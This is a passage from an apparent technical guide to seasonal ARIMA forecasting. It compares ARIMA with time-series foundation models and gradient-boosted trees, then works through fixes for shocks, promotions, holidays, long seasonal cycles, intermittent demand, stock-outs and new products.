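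The researchers forecast 101 monthly US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data, to limit leakage. ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE of the ten methods, at 0.540 against 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The medians were much closer, at 0.411 and 0.426, because a few bad forecasts raised TimesFM-3's mean. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

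These macroeconomic forecasts all cover the same 18 months of one economy, so they are far from 101 independent tests. Many of the series also have little seasonality, because agencies have removed it or because, like interest rates, they never had much. The result is better evidence about how ARIMA handles trends than about its seasonal terms.

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about foundation models in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, a study of New Zealand's economy. They report that Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai could match or outperform classical models, including ARIMA, and recovered faster after economic shocks. They forecast annual growth rates, which are already seasonal differences, so the comparison is also weak evidence about seasonal terms. Their data run from 1999 to 2024,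 including the COVID-19 period, so indirect leakage could account for some of the advantage if a model's training data covered other economies in 2020.

Speed can matter more than a 1 per cent difference in accuracy. On monthly-type series of 96 observations, automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on a 12-thread processor without a graphics card. For 10,000 such series, TimesFM-3 would take about 8 minutes, while automatic ARIMA would take 6.6 hours on one core, or about 33 minutes if the work were split perfectly across 12 cores. However, Google's licence allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's parameters. A business would need separate terms or another model, such as TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2, which gave less consistent results on the simulated series.

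### Monthly data against hourly data

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, found a much clearer lead for foundation models. They compared six versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama with four methods that need less computing power: the seasonal naive forecast, ETS, automatic ARIMA and XGBoost, a machine-learning program. They trained these four on 2 to 100 per cent of the available training data. On 16 of the 30 public datasets, the best foundation model beat the best of the four at every training size they could test.

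The results look different when grouped by how often the data arrive. The table counts the datasets on which a foundation model was still ahead after the cheaper methods had used all the training data:

| Frequency | Datasets | Foundation model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1 | 1 |
| Monthly | 5 | 0 |
| Weekly | 3 | 3 |
| Daily | 7 | 4 |
| Hourly | 8 | 7 |
| More often than hourly | 6 | 3 |

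Classical methods were the most accurate on all five monthly datasets. ARIMA was best on two, ETS on two and the seasonal naive forecast on one. On the M3 monthly data, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.60, compared with 2.06 for the best foundation model. The foundation models' lead comes mostly from hourly data, such as traffic and electricity, where ARIMA was at a disadvantage for two reasons.

A SARIMA model has only one seasonal period, while hourly data usually have both a daily and a weekly pattern. The researchers also limited ARIMA to save computing time, estimating its coefficients from at most 200 observations and capping the seasonal period at 24. In data recorded every 15 minutes, one day has 96 observations, so the model could not include the daily pattern and its coefficients came from about two days of data. Chronos-Bolt could use 2,048 observations, or three weeks. These limits are a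 practical problem for anyone using SARIMA on such data, but they don't affect a monthly series with ten years of history.

The monthly results are also weak evidence for ARIMA. Jerome and Simon reduced each large collection to one series by averaging its members, sometimes 50 or more of them. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the result is smoother than a typical product's sales. Three of the five monthly test periods were also too short for more than one forecast. The comparison between frequencies is more informative than any single monthly score.

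Leakage may also have contributed to the foundation models' lead. The 30 datasets include the Australian electricity series and the ETT transformer-temperature datasets. Meyer and colleagues found both in the training data of some foundation models, though not necessarily the one that did best in this test. Machine-learning researchers have shared public hourly datasets like these for years, but a firm's own hourly sales have not circulated in this way, so the firm should expect a smaller advantage from foundation models than these results suggest.

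Jerome and Simon also found that further training on the target series rarely helped. With the full data, it improved the best foundation model's error by a median of 0.6 per cent, and on short series it sometimes raised the error, by up to 52 per cent. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, report a related result for one home's daily electricity use. After further training, an earlier TimesFM model with about 500 million parameters had a mean absolute error of 4.49, while a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained only on that home's data, had an error of 4.28. One household is a very small sample, but it shows that a large pretrained model can be less accurate than a small one when the new series differs from the large model's training data.

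### Gradient-boosted trees and extra information

Retailers can also train a machine-learning model on their own sales, and gradient-boosted trees are a common choice. The software builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. The inputs can include past sales, prices, promotions and the day of the week. Retailers usually train one model on thousands of products together. LightGBM and XGBoost are the best-known programs.

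*Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2025) tested both on daily sales of hygiene products at a retailer in south-east Europe, forecasting up to 365 days ahead. About 70 per cent of the series had intermittent demand, and the inputs included promotions and the prices of nearby competitors. The table compares the trees with three neural networks trained separately for each product group.

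| Method | RMSSE, original data | RMSSE, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.758 | 1.205 |
| XGBoost | 0.759 | 0.831 |
| N-HiTS (neural network) | 0.930 | 0.876 |
| N-BEATS (neural network) | 0.951 | 1.083 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (neural network) | 0.952 | 1.076 |

On the original data, the two tree programs had errors at least 18 per cent lower than the best neural network. But that comparison may not be fair, because for the neural networks the researchers used only the series with at least 730 training observations, roughly a tenth of the total. After they filled the gaps, nearly all the series were long enough, and XGBoost's lead over the best network shrank to 5 per cent. LightGBM did much worse on the filled data, so data preparation mattered as much as the choice of method.

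The study did not test ARIMA, so M5 remains the more direct evidence that tree-based models can beat it on daily product sales. As in M5, the tree-based models could use prices and promotions, so the retail result doesn't show that they would win on a single monthly series with no extra information.

Other tests suggest that they often wouldn't. When Jerome and Simon trained XGBoost on one series at a time, it had the worst mean MASE of the four less computationally demanding methods, 2.43 compared with 1.64 for ARIMA. A tree forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so it has trouble following a trend beyond the range of its training data. The airline series peaks at 622,000 passengers, so a tree model trained on the raw figures could hardly forecast more than that for July 1961, while the airline model forecasts 670,000. Differencing the series first would largely remove this problem, but Jerome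 and Simon did not do so.

ARIMA can also compare better with other methods when related variables are available. On the TempusBench tasks that supplied them, Goktas and colleagues ranked ARIMA 16th of 47 methods, and it won 57 per cent of its comparisons by MASE, up from 42 per cent on tasks with a single series. TiRex, which led the single-series ranking, fell from 75 to 68 per cent, while Chronos-2, which can use related variables, rose from 67 to 79 per cent. The two sets of tasks contain different data, which may also explain some of these changes. Still, the results suggest that a retailer with known prices and promotions should include them as regressors in its SARIMA baseline before concluding that a newer method forecasts better.

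## Where the model fails on business data and what to do

A seasonal ARIMA model uses only a series' own past values, so it doesn't directly account for influences such as prices and promotions. It also has trouble with sudden shocks, long or overlapping seasonal cycles, and products that rarely sell. Each problem produces recognisable signs in the forecasts or residuals. The remedies all require something extra, usually data or another assumption.

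### How a surprise returns a year later

Suppose a hotel chain buys 200 fans from the shop one March and never orders again. The shop forecasts its sales in units, using a model of the airline form with θ = −0.4 and Θ = −0.56. Rearranging the model equation gives the error of each one-month-ahead forecast:

ε(t) = [(1 − B)/(1 − 0.4B)] × [(1 − B^12)/(1 − 0.56B^12)] y(t)

Long division turns each fraction into a series of weights on past values:

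(1 − B)/(1 − 0.4B) = 1 − 0.6B − 0.24B² − 0.096B³ − …

(1 − B^12)/(1 − 0.56B^12) = 1 − 0.44B^12 − 0.25B^24 − …

A one-month spike adds L to one value of y, so multiplying L by these weights gives the error the spike causes in each later month. A permanent shift adds L to every value from then on, so its errors are running totals of the spike's errors: L, then L − 0.6L = 0.4L, then 0.4L − 0.24L = 0.16L. The table shows both as multiples of L. If L is positive, a negative entry means the forecast was too high.

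| Months after the event | One-month spike | Permanent shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| 12 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 13 | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| 24 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

After the hotel's order, the shop's forecast for April is 120 fans too high, because the model treats 60 per cent of the unexpected sales as a lasting rise. By summer the error has almost gone. The following March the forecast is 88 fans too high, because the model also treats 44 per cent of them as a change in the seasonal pattern. The seasonal naive forecast would be 200 fans too high that month.

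A permanent shift causes the same error a year later for a different reason. By then the model has fully adjusted to the new level, but it still adds 0.44L to its forecast for the calendar month in which the shift began.

The second month's forecast error helps distinguish a spike from a shift. After a spike, it has the opposite sign from the first month's error. After a shift, it has the same sign and is less than half as large. Ordinary shocks obscure this pattern unless L is several times their usual size.

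### Air travel in 2020

The US Transportation Security Administration screened about 2.3 million airport passengers a day in April 2019 and about 110,000 a day in April 2020, a fall of 95 per cent. The fall is 3.0 on the log scale, about 80 times the standard deviation of the airline model's shocks.

If the whole fall had come in April 2020, an unadjusted model with the same coefficients would have put 44 per cent of it into the seasonal pattern. Its one-month-ahead forecast for April 2021 would have been too low by 0.44 × 3.0 = 1.32 on the log scale, or 73 per cent. Travel began to collapse in March, which would have split the error between the two months. The seasonal naive forecast would have been even less accurate, because it would have repeated the April 2020 figure of 110,000 a day, and the actual figure for April 2021 was about 1.4 million.

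The prediction intervals would also have been too wide. One error of 3.0 among 131 ordinary ones raises the estimated standard deviation of the shocks from 0.037 to about 0.26, which makes every later interval about seven times as wide.

*Seasonal Adjustment of Weekly Data* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, compares four ways of removing the seasonal pattern from weekly series and reports that the pandemic made the task harder. None worked perfectly on every series.

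### Dummies, cleaning and shorter histories

An analyst can account for a shock with an intervention variable, a column of zeros and ones whose coefficient the software estimates together with the others. A pulse is 1 in the unusual month and 0 in all others. The model is then fitted as if that month's value were missing, which prevents the echo. A step is 1 from the month of the event onwards and shifts the level permanently.

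The analyst often has to choose before knowing which kind of event it was. The table shows the error that each choice causes in the next month's forecast after a surprise of size L:

| Treatment of the surprise | If it was a spike | If it was a lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0 | L |
| No adjustment | −0.6L | 0.4L |
| Step | −L | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the change will last. The expected squared error, in units of L², is p with a pulse, 1 − p with a step, and 0.36 − 0.2p with no adjustment. Leaving the model alone therefore gives the lowest expected error when p is between 0.3 and 0.8. A shop that knows the hotel's order was a single purchase should use a pulse at once, but one that has just lost 20 per cent of its sales for no known reason should usually wait another month or two.

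Long disruptions are harder to model. If each of fifteen pandemic months gets its own pulse dummy, those months have no influence on the forecasts, and the analyst still has to decide when normal trading resumed. A few dummies for distinct phases, such as closure and partial reopening, use fewer coefficients but assume that the effect was constant within each phase.

Outlier adjustment replaces unusual values before fitting, often automatically. It suits a firm with thousands of series that nobody can inspect, but an automatic rule can mistake a real peak, such as the first year of a successful Christmas range, for an error. Adjustment also removes evidence of risk. If a warehouse floods once in five years and the software replaces the affected values, the prediction intervals won't allow for another flood.

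Starting the history after the break avoids both problems but discards the earlier data. A firm that began its record in July 2021 would have 65 monthly values by November 2026, enough to fit the airline model but too few to estimate the seasonal coefficient precisely. If the break changed only the level and the seasonal pattern survived, keeping the old data and adding a step works better.

### Promotions, prices and moving holidays

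The shop might cut fan prices in June one year and in August the next. If the June promotion raised sales by 30 per cent, the model carries part of that increase into its forecast for the following June, which is then about 12 per cent too high. Its August forecast leaves out the effect of the new promotion. More past sales figures won't fix these errors, because the dates of future promotions are in the promotion calendar.

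A regression with ARIMA errors adds such information. *Dynamic regression models*, a set of University of New Mexico slides, gives the general form, shown here with errors that follow the airline model:

y(t) = β0 + β1x1(t) + … + βkxk(t) + η(t)

(1 − B)(1 − B^12)η(t) = (1 + θB)(1 + ΘB^12)ε(t)

Each x is a regressor, such as a promotion dummy or the logarithm of price, and each β measures the effect of one regressor. Ordinary regression assumes that the part the regressors don't explain is white noise. Here that part, η(t), has its own trend, season and autocorrelation, and only the shock ε(t) is white noise. The software estimates all the coefficients together.

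If y is the logarithm of sales and a promotion raises sales by 30 per cent, the promotion's coefficient β is ln 1.3, or about 0.26. A forecast of 500 fans for August then becomes 650 if the shop plans a promotion. If x is the logarithm of price and β is −2, a price cut of 10 per cent raises the forecast by about 23 per cent.

Differencing the first equation also differences every x. If the shop holds the same sale every November, the seasonal difference of the sale's dummy variable is always zero, so the software can't estimate the sale's effect. The forecasts still include the sale because it is part of the seasonal pattern, but the model can't predict what would happen if the shop cancelled it. A price that has hardly moved in five years causes a similar problem, because the data contain little evidence of how customers respond to price changes.

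A promotion can also affect sales in the months before and after it. *Causal models and predictors*, a chapter in Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen's *Demand forecasting for executives and professionals*, describes customers who stock up during a promotion and buy less afterwards, and others who hold off because they expect one. An analyst can allow for this by adding dummies for the months before and after the promotion, which means estimating two more coefficients.

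A common regressor for Easter is the share of the eight days before Easter Sunday that fall in each month. For March, this share was 1 in 1959, 0 in 1960 and 7/8 in 1961. Over the twelve years of the airline series, all eight days fell in March only three times, in 1951, 1956 and 1959, so even a long record gives only a rough estimate of the effect. Lunar New Year, Islamic holidays and, in daily data, paydays need similar regressors.

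### Regressors that nobody knows yet

To forecast sales with a regressor, the shop needs the regressor's future values. It knows its own promotions and the date of Easter, but it has to forecast the weather. In their chapter, Kolassa and colleagues recommend starting with regressors whose values are known in advance. They also point out that temperature may add little to a model that already has a seasonal pattern, because both mostly reflect the time of year.

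The software's prediction intervals leave out this extra uncertainty, as the textbook section *Forecasting* warns. Suppose fan sales rise by 4 per cent for each degree and next month's temperature forecast has a typical error of 2 degrees. This adds an error of 0.08 on the log scale. If the model's shocks have a standard deviation of 0.06, the combined standard deviation is √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10, so the interval should be two thirds wider than the one the software prints.

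A good regressor can still improve forecasts far more than a better time-series model can. *Causal models and predictors* forecasts a product's monthly sales one month ahead from twelve successive origins. A regression on that month's advertising spending had a mean absolute error of 1,954, compared with 4,810 for exponential smoothing. Adding monthly dummies to the regression raised its error to 2,590, and averaging the regression and smoothing forecasts gave an error of 2,861.

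The series was unusually well suited to forecasting from advertising data. Sales had a correlation of 0.87 with spending in the same month, and the best smoothing models had neither trend nor season, so past sales had little pattern to forecast from. The test didn't include ARIMA. A firm that sets its advertising budget from the sales it expects would see a high correlation even if the advertisements had no effect. The regression would still forecast well while the firm kept setting its budget this way, but it couldn't show how cutting the budget would affect sales.

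Trying many regressors, like trying many model orders, risks finding one that fits by chance, so a regressor should stay in the model only if it improves forecasts on held-out months.

### Long and overlapping seasonal cycles

Seasonal ARIMA was designed for periods such as 4 and 12. R's ARIMA functions accept a seasonal period of up to 350, but OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* reports that they usually run out of memory above about 200. Long periods would still cause a statistical problem with more memory. A seasonal difference of daily data compares 14 July with 14 July last year, without using 13 and 15 July, which are also informative about the time of year. Each day's seasonal estimate therefore rests on one noisy value a year.

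Weekly data add an alignment problem. Evans, Monsell and Sverchkov (2021), in *Review of Available Programs for Seasonal Adjustment of Weekly Data*, note that a year can have 52 or 53 weeks, while standard adjustment programs assume a constant period. The week containing a given holiday also changes from year to year.

Fourier terms describe the yearly pattern with smooth waves instead. R-bloggers' *Forecasting with long seasonal periods* gives the formula:

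y(t) = a + Σ [αk sin(2πkt/m) + βk cos(2πkt/m)] + η(t), summed over k = 1 to K

Here η(t) is an ARIMA process, as in the regression above. The value of m need not be a whole number, and for weekly data it is 52.18. The first pair of terms completes one wave a year, the second pair two, and so on.

Suppose the shop models the logarithm of weekly fan sales with one sine-cosine pair, which needs two coefficients where weekly dummies would need 51. The software estimates α1 = −0.14 and β1 = −0.48. Together they make a wave of height √(0.14² + 0.48²) = 0.5, which peaks about 28 weeks into the year, in mid-July. Sales are exp(0.5) = 1.65 times their middle level at the peak and 0.61 times that level in January.

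Adding pairs lets the pattern take a less regular shape. In OTexts' example of monthly spending in Australian cafés and restaurants, AICc was lowest with five pairs (K = 5). Monthly data allow at most six, which is equivalent to using monthly dummies. For long periods, AICc tends to choose too many pairs, according to OTexts' *Complex seasonality*.

Smooth waves fit gradual changes well but sudden ones badly. With K = 3, the fastest wave takes more than 17 weeks to complete a cycle, so the waves can't reproduce a jump in sales in the week before Christmas. The usual remedy is to add a dummy variable for the holiday.

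The larger drawback of Fourier terms is that they hold the seasonal pattern fixed. OTexts describes this as minor except in long series, because seasonal patterns tend to be stable. That is reasonable for a shop with four years of weekly data, which is barely enough to measure a drifting pattern. It is less convincing for a series like the airline data, where the fitted model revises the pattern by 44 per cent a year.

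For daily data, the forecaster can model the yearly cycle with Fourier terms (m = 365.25) and the weekly cycle by letting η(t) follow a SARIMA model with a period of 7. The weekly pattern can then drift while the yearly one stays fixed. If the weekly pattern is stable, six day-of-week dummies are simpler.

The longer the seasonal cycles, the more coefficients Fourier terms save compared with dummy variables. *Complex seasonality* describes a model of calls to a bank in five-minute intervals, with 169 intervals in a day and 845 in a five-day week. The model uses 10 pairs of sine and cosine terms for the daily cycle and 5 for the weekly one. The fifth weekly pair duplicates the first daily pair, so the model needs 28 Fourier coefficients, whereas dummy variables for the intervals of the week would need 844.

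A more flexible model can clearly beat SARIMA on such data. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, forecast the next day's hourly electricity demand for 37 US utilities. Their own model combines Fourier terms, holidays, temperature forecasts and recent demand.

| Method | Mean absolute percentage error | MASE |
|---|---|---|
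| Seasonal naive | 9.46% | 1.00 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 7.35% | 0.77 |
| XGBoost | 5.53% | 0.59 |
| Triebe and colleagues' model | 4.21% | 0.58 |

Their model's percentage error was 43 per cent lower than ARIMA's, and its MASE was 25 per cent lower. The model also contains two neural networks trained on all the utilities together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain an ARIMA model would get from adding Fourier terms and temperature.

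### Decomposing the series first

Decomposition is an alternative for firms that expect the seasonal pattern to change. The forecaster uses STL to estimate a seasonal component for each cycle, removes these components, fits a non-seasonal ARIMA model to what is left, and adds the latest seasonal values to the ARIMA forecast. If the ARIMA forecast is 100 fans for a Saturday in July, and the latest seasonal values are +25 for Saturdays and +40 for mid-July, the final forecast is 165.

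OTexts uses this approach for the bank calls, with exponential smoothing in place of ARIMA. It is fast because the ARIMA model needs no seasonal terms, and the forecaster can set how quickly each pattern changes. But the forecaster has to choose that speed, and a setting that is too flexible copies last year's noise into next year's forecast. Prediction intervals from the ARIMA step alone are also too narrow, because that step treats the seasonal components as known.

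A firm that orders once a month can avoid most of these difficulties by summing its daily sales into monthly totals. It loses the detail within each month, but it can use an ordinary SARIMA model with a period of 12.

### Sporadic demand and small counts

The normal distribution fails when a product sells only occasionally, because it gives too much probability to negative sales. Suppose monthly demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. If demand averages 20 units, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives almost no probability to negative sales, but if demand averages 0.2 units, the probability is 33 per cent. *Count data and intermittent demand*, from the same book as the chapter on regressors, advises against both ARIMA and exponential smoothing for such products.

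Products with irregular demand can make up most of a shop's range. Hobor and colleagues classified about 75,000 daily series, one for each product in each shop, and found that only 2.4 per cent had smooth demand. Another 23 per cent had lumpy demand, meaning that sales were rare and varied widely in size.

Croston's method, published in 1972, smooths two quantities separately: the size of each sale and the interval from one sale to the next. Dividing the first by the second gives the forecast per month. Suppose the smoothed size is 4 units, the smoothed interval is 5 months and the smoothing weight is 0.1. The forecast is 4/5 = 0.8 units a month. If a customer then buys 6 units, 3 months after the last sale, the updates are:

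Size: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2

Interval: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8

Forecast: 4.2/4.8 = 0.875

The interval between sales has to include the month of the sale. *Count data and intermittent demand* counts only the empty months, which would double the forecast for a product that sells every second month.

Croston's forecasts are too high on average because the method divides by an uncertain estimate of the interval. If the true interval is 5 months and the estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the average of 1/4 and 1/6 is 0.208, which is higher than the true value of 1/5, or 0.2. Syntetos and Boylan's correction multiplies the forecast by 1 minus half the smoothing weight, as Nixtla describes for its own software. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, the forecast of 0.875 in the earlier example becomes 0.95 × 0.875 = 0.83.

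Croston's method updates only when a sale occurs, so if customers abandon the product, the forecast stays at 0.83. Someone has to check for dead stock separately. The method may also improve little on simpler ones, such as the historical average, when demand arrives at a steady rate, as in the simulations in the previous section. It is more useful when the rate drifts.

A forecast of 0.83 is also not enough to decide how many units to keep on the shelf. A part that sells one unit every 10 weeks and another that sells ten units every 100 weeks both average 0.1 a week, but the second needs ten units in stock to fill its typical order. According to *Time series of counts*, Croston's method has no formula for prediction intervals because it doesn't correspond to a statistical model.

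Stock decisions therefore need a distribution designed for counts. *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories* (Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, 2012) examines three. The Poisson has one parameter, and the negative binomial adds a second to allow for more variable demand. A hurdle model separates the chance of any sale from the size of the sale. *Package {fable.intermittent}* (Damato) provides methods of this kind in R, all of which forecast the whole distribution.

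Adding up sales over longer periods or several shops is often the easier remedy. A product that averages 0.2 sales a day sells nothing on 82 per cent of days. Over 30 days it averages 6 sales, and a month without a sale is very rare. The shop can then forecast the monthly total with a standard method, if it doesn't need to know which days the sales will come on.

### Sales capped by stock-outs

Sales records measure what customers bought, which is less than they wanted if the shelf was empty. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 fans, and the shop stocks 100. Its sales are 80, 100 or 100, with an average of 93. If it then stocks 93, average sales fall to 89, and stocking 89 lowers them to 86. The forecasts look accurate throughout because they predict the capped sales. A plot of sales against stock reveals the problem, since sales in busy months equal the stock level.

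*Predicting Demand from Sales Data in the Presence of Stockouts* finds that the bias depends on how often stock runs out, how variable demand is, and how strongly demand correlates from one period to the next.

Treating a sold-out month as missing works if a late delivery emptied the shelf, because the gap is then unrelated to demand. If high demand caused the stock-out, it makes the estimate worse. In the example, only the months with a demand of 80 would remain, so the estimate would fall from 93 to 80.

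A better estimate uses the sales rate before the stock ran out. If the shop sold 100 fans in the first 20 days of a 30-day month, demand was probably about 150. This assumes customers would have kept arriving at the same rate, which is doubtful if the sales came in a heatwave that ended on day 20. A censored model instead treats the month's demand as "at least 100". It makes fewer assumptions about the missing days but needs specialist software. All these remedies require a record of when each product was out of stock, which many firms don't keep.

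### New products

A new product has no past seasons, so a SARIMA model can't learn its seasonal pattern. When a company's range changes often, this affects many of its products. In Hobor and colleagues' data, about 30 per cent of products disappeared during the training period, and 10 per cent of products in the later test period were new. Many products were on sale for only about six months. As a simple benchmark, the researchers forecast each new product using the average of its product group.

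A shop can improve on that average once it has some sales. Suppose a new fan sells 40 units in May, and fans as a group sell 0.8 times their monthly average in May and 1.8 times in July. The new fan's estimated monthly average is 40/0.8 = 50 units, so its July forecast is 50 × 1.8 = 90. This assumes that the new fan follows the same seasonal pattern as other fans. Launch publicity may also have inflated the May figure, and an error of 10 units in May becomes an error of 22.5 in July.

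If the fan replaces an older one, the shop can join the two sales records and add a step dummy at the changeover. It then has enough history for a SARIMA model, but it has to assume that both products have the same seasonal pattern.

### Seasonal swings that change with the level

If a model of untransformed sales makes larger summer errors as the business grows, the usual remedy is to take logarithms. This assumes that the seasonal swing is a constant percentage of sales, which may not hold after a sudden change in the level of sales.

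Suppose a shop sells 400 units in January and 600 in July, and then wins a contract for 500 units every month. January sales rise to 900. A model fitted to the logarithm of sales still applies the old 50 per cent rise from January to July, so it forecasts 1,350 for July, but actual sales are 600 + 500 = 1,100. Forecasting the contract separately from the shop's other sales avoids this error.

The same problem affected US unemployment statistics in 2020. In late August, the seasonal factors for new benefit claims put claims about 18 per cent below their underlying level. That would be a dip of 38,000 at a normal level of 210,000 a week, but claims were running at about a million, so it became a dip of more than 180,000. The Labor Department switched to additive factors, which are fixed numbers of claims, for the week ending 29 August. Actual claims rose slightly that week, from about 826,000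 to 833,000, while the published seasonally adjusted figure fell from 1.01 million to 881,000, mostly because of the change of method.

Additive factors have the opposite weakness when a business grows steadily, as in the airline series. The choice depends on why the level changed. If the business has more customers of the same kind, the seasonal swings should grow with sales, but a new source of demand may have a different seasonal pattern or none.

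### Signs, causes and first remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One large error, then a smaller one of opposite sign | One-month spike | Pulse dummy for that month |
| Several errors of the same sign that shrink quickly | Permanent shift | Let the model adapt, and add a step dummy once the shift is clear |
| A large error 12 months after an unusual month | Echo of the earlier shock | Dummy for the earlier event |
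| Errors concentrated in promotion months | Missing regressor | Promotion dummy with planned future dates |
| March and April errors of opposite sign | Moving Easter | Easter regressor |
| Daily forecasts that miss the summer peak | A yearly cycle missing from a weekly model | Fourier terms with a period of 365.25 |
| Weekly peaks that slip over the years | Seasonal period rounded to 52 | Fourier terms with a period of 52.18 |
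| Many zeros, and intervals that include negative sales | Sporadic demand | Longer time periods, or a Croston-type method |
| Sales that stop at the stock level in busy months | Stock-outs | Demand estimates based on stock records |
| Less than two years of sales | New product | Seasonal pattern of the product group |
| Errors that grow with sales | Swings proportional to the level | Logarithms |
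| Peak forecasts too high after a jump in sales | New demand without the old seasonal pattern | Separate forecast for the new demand |
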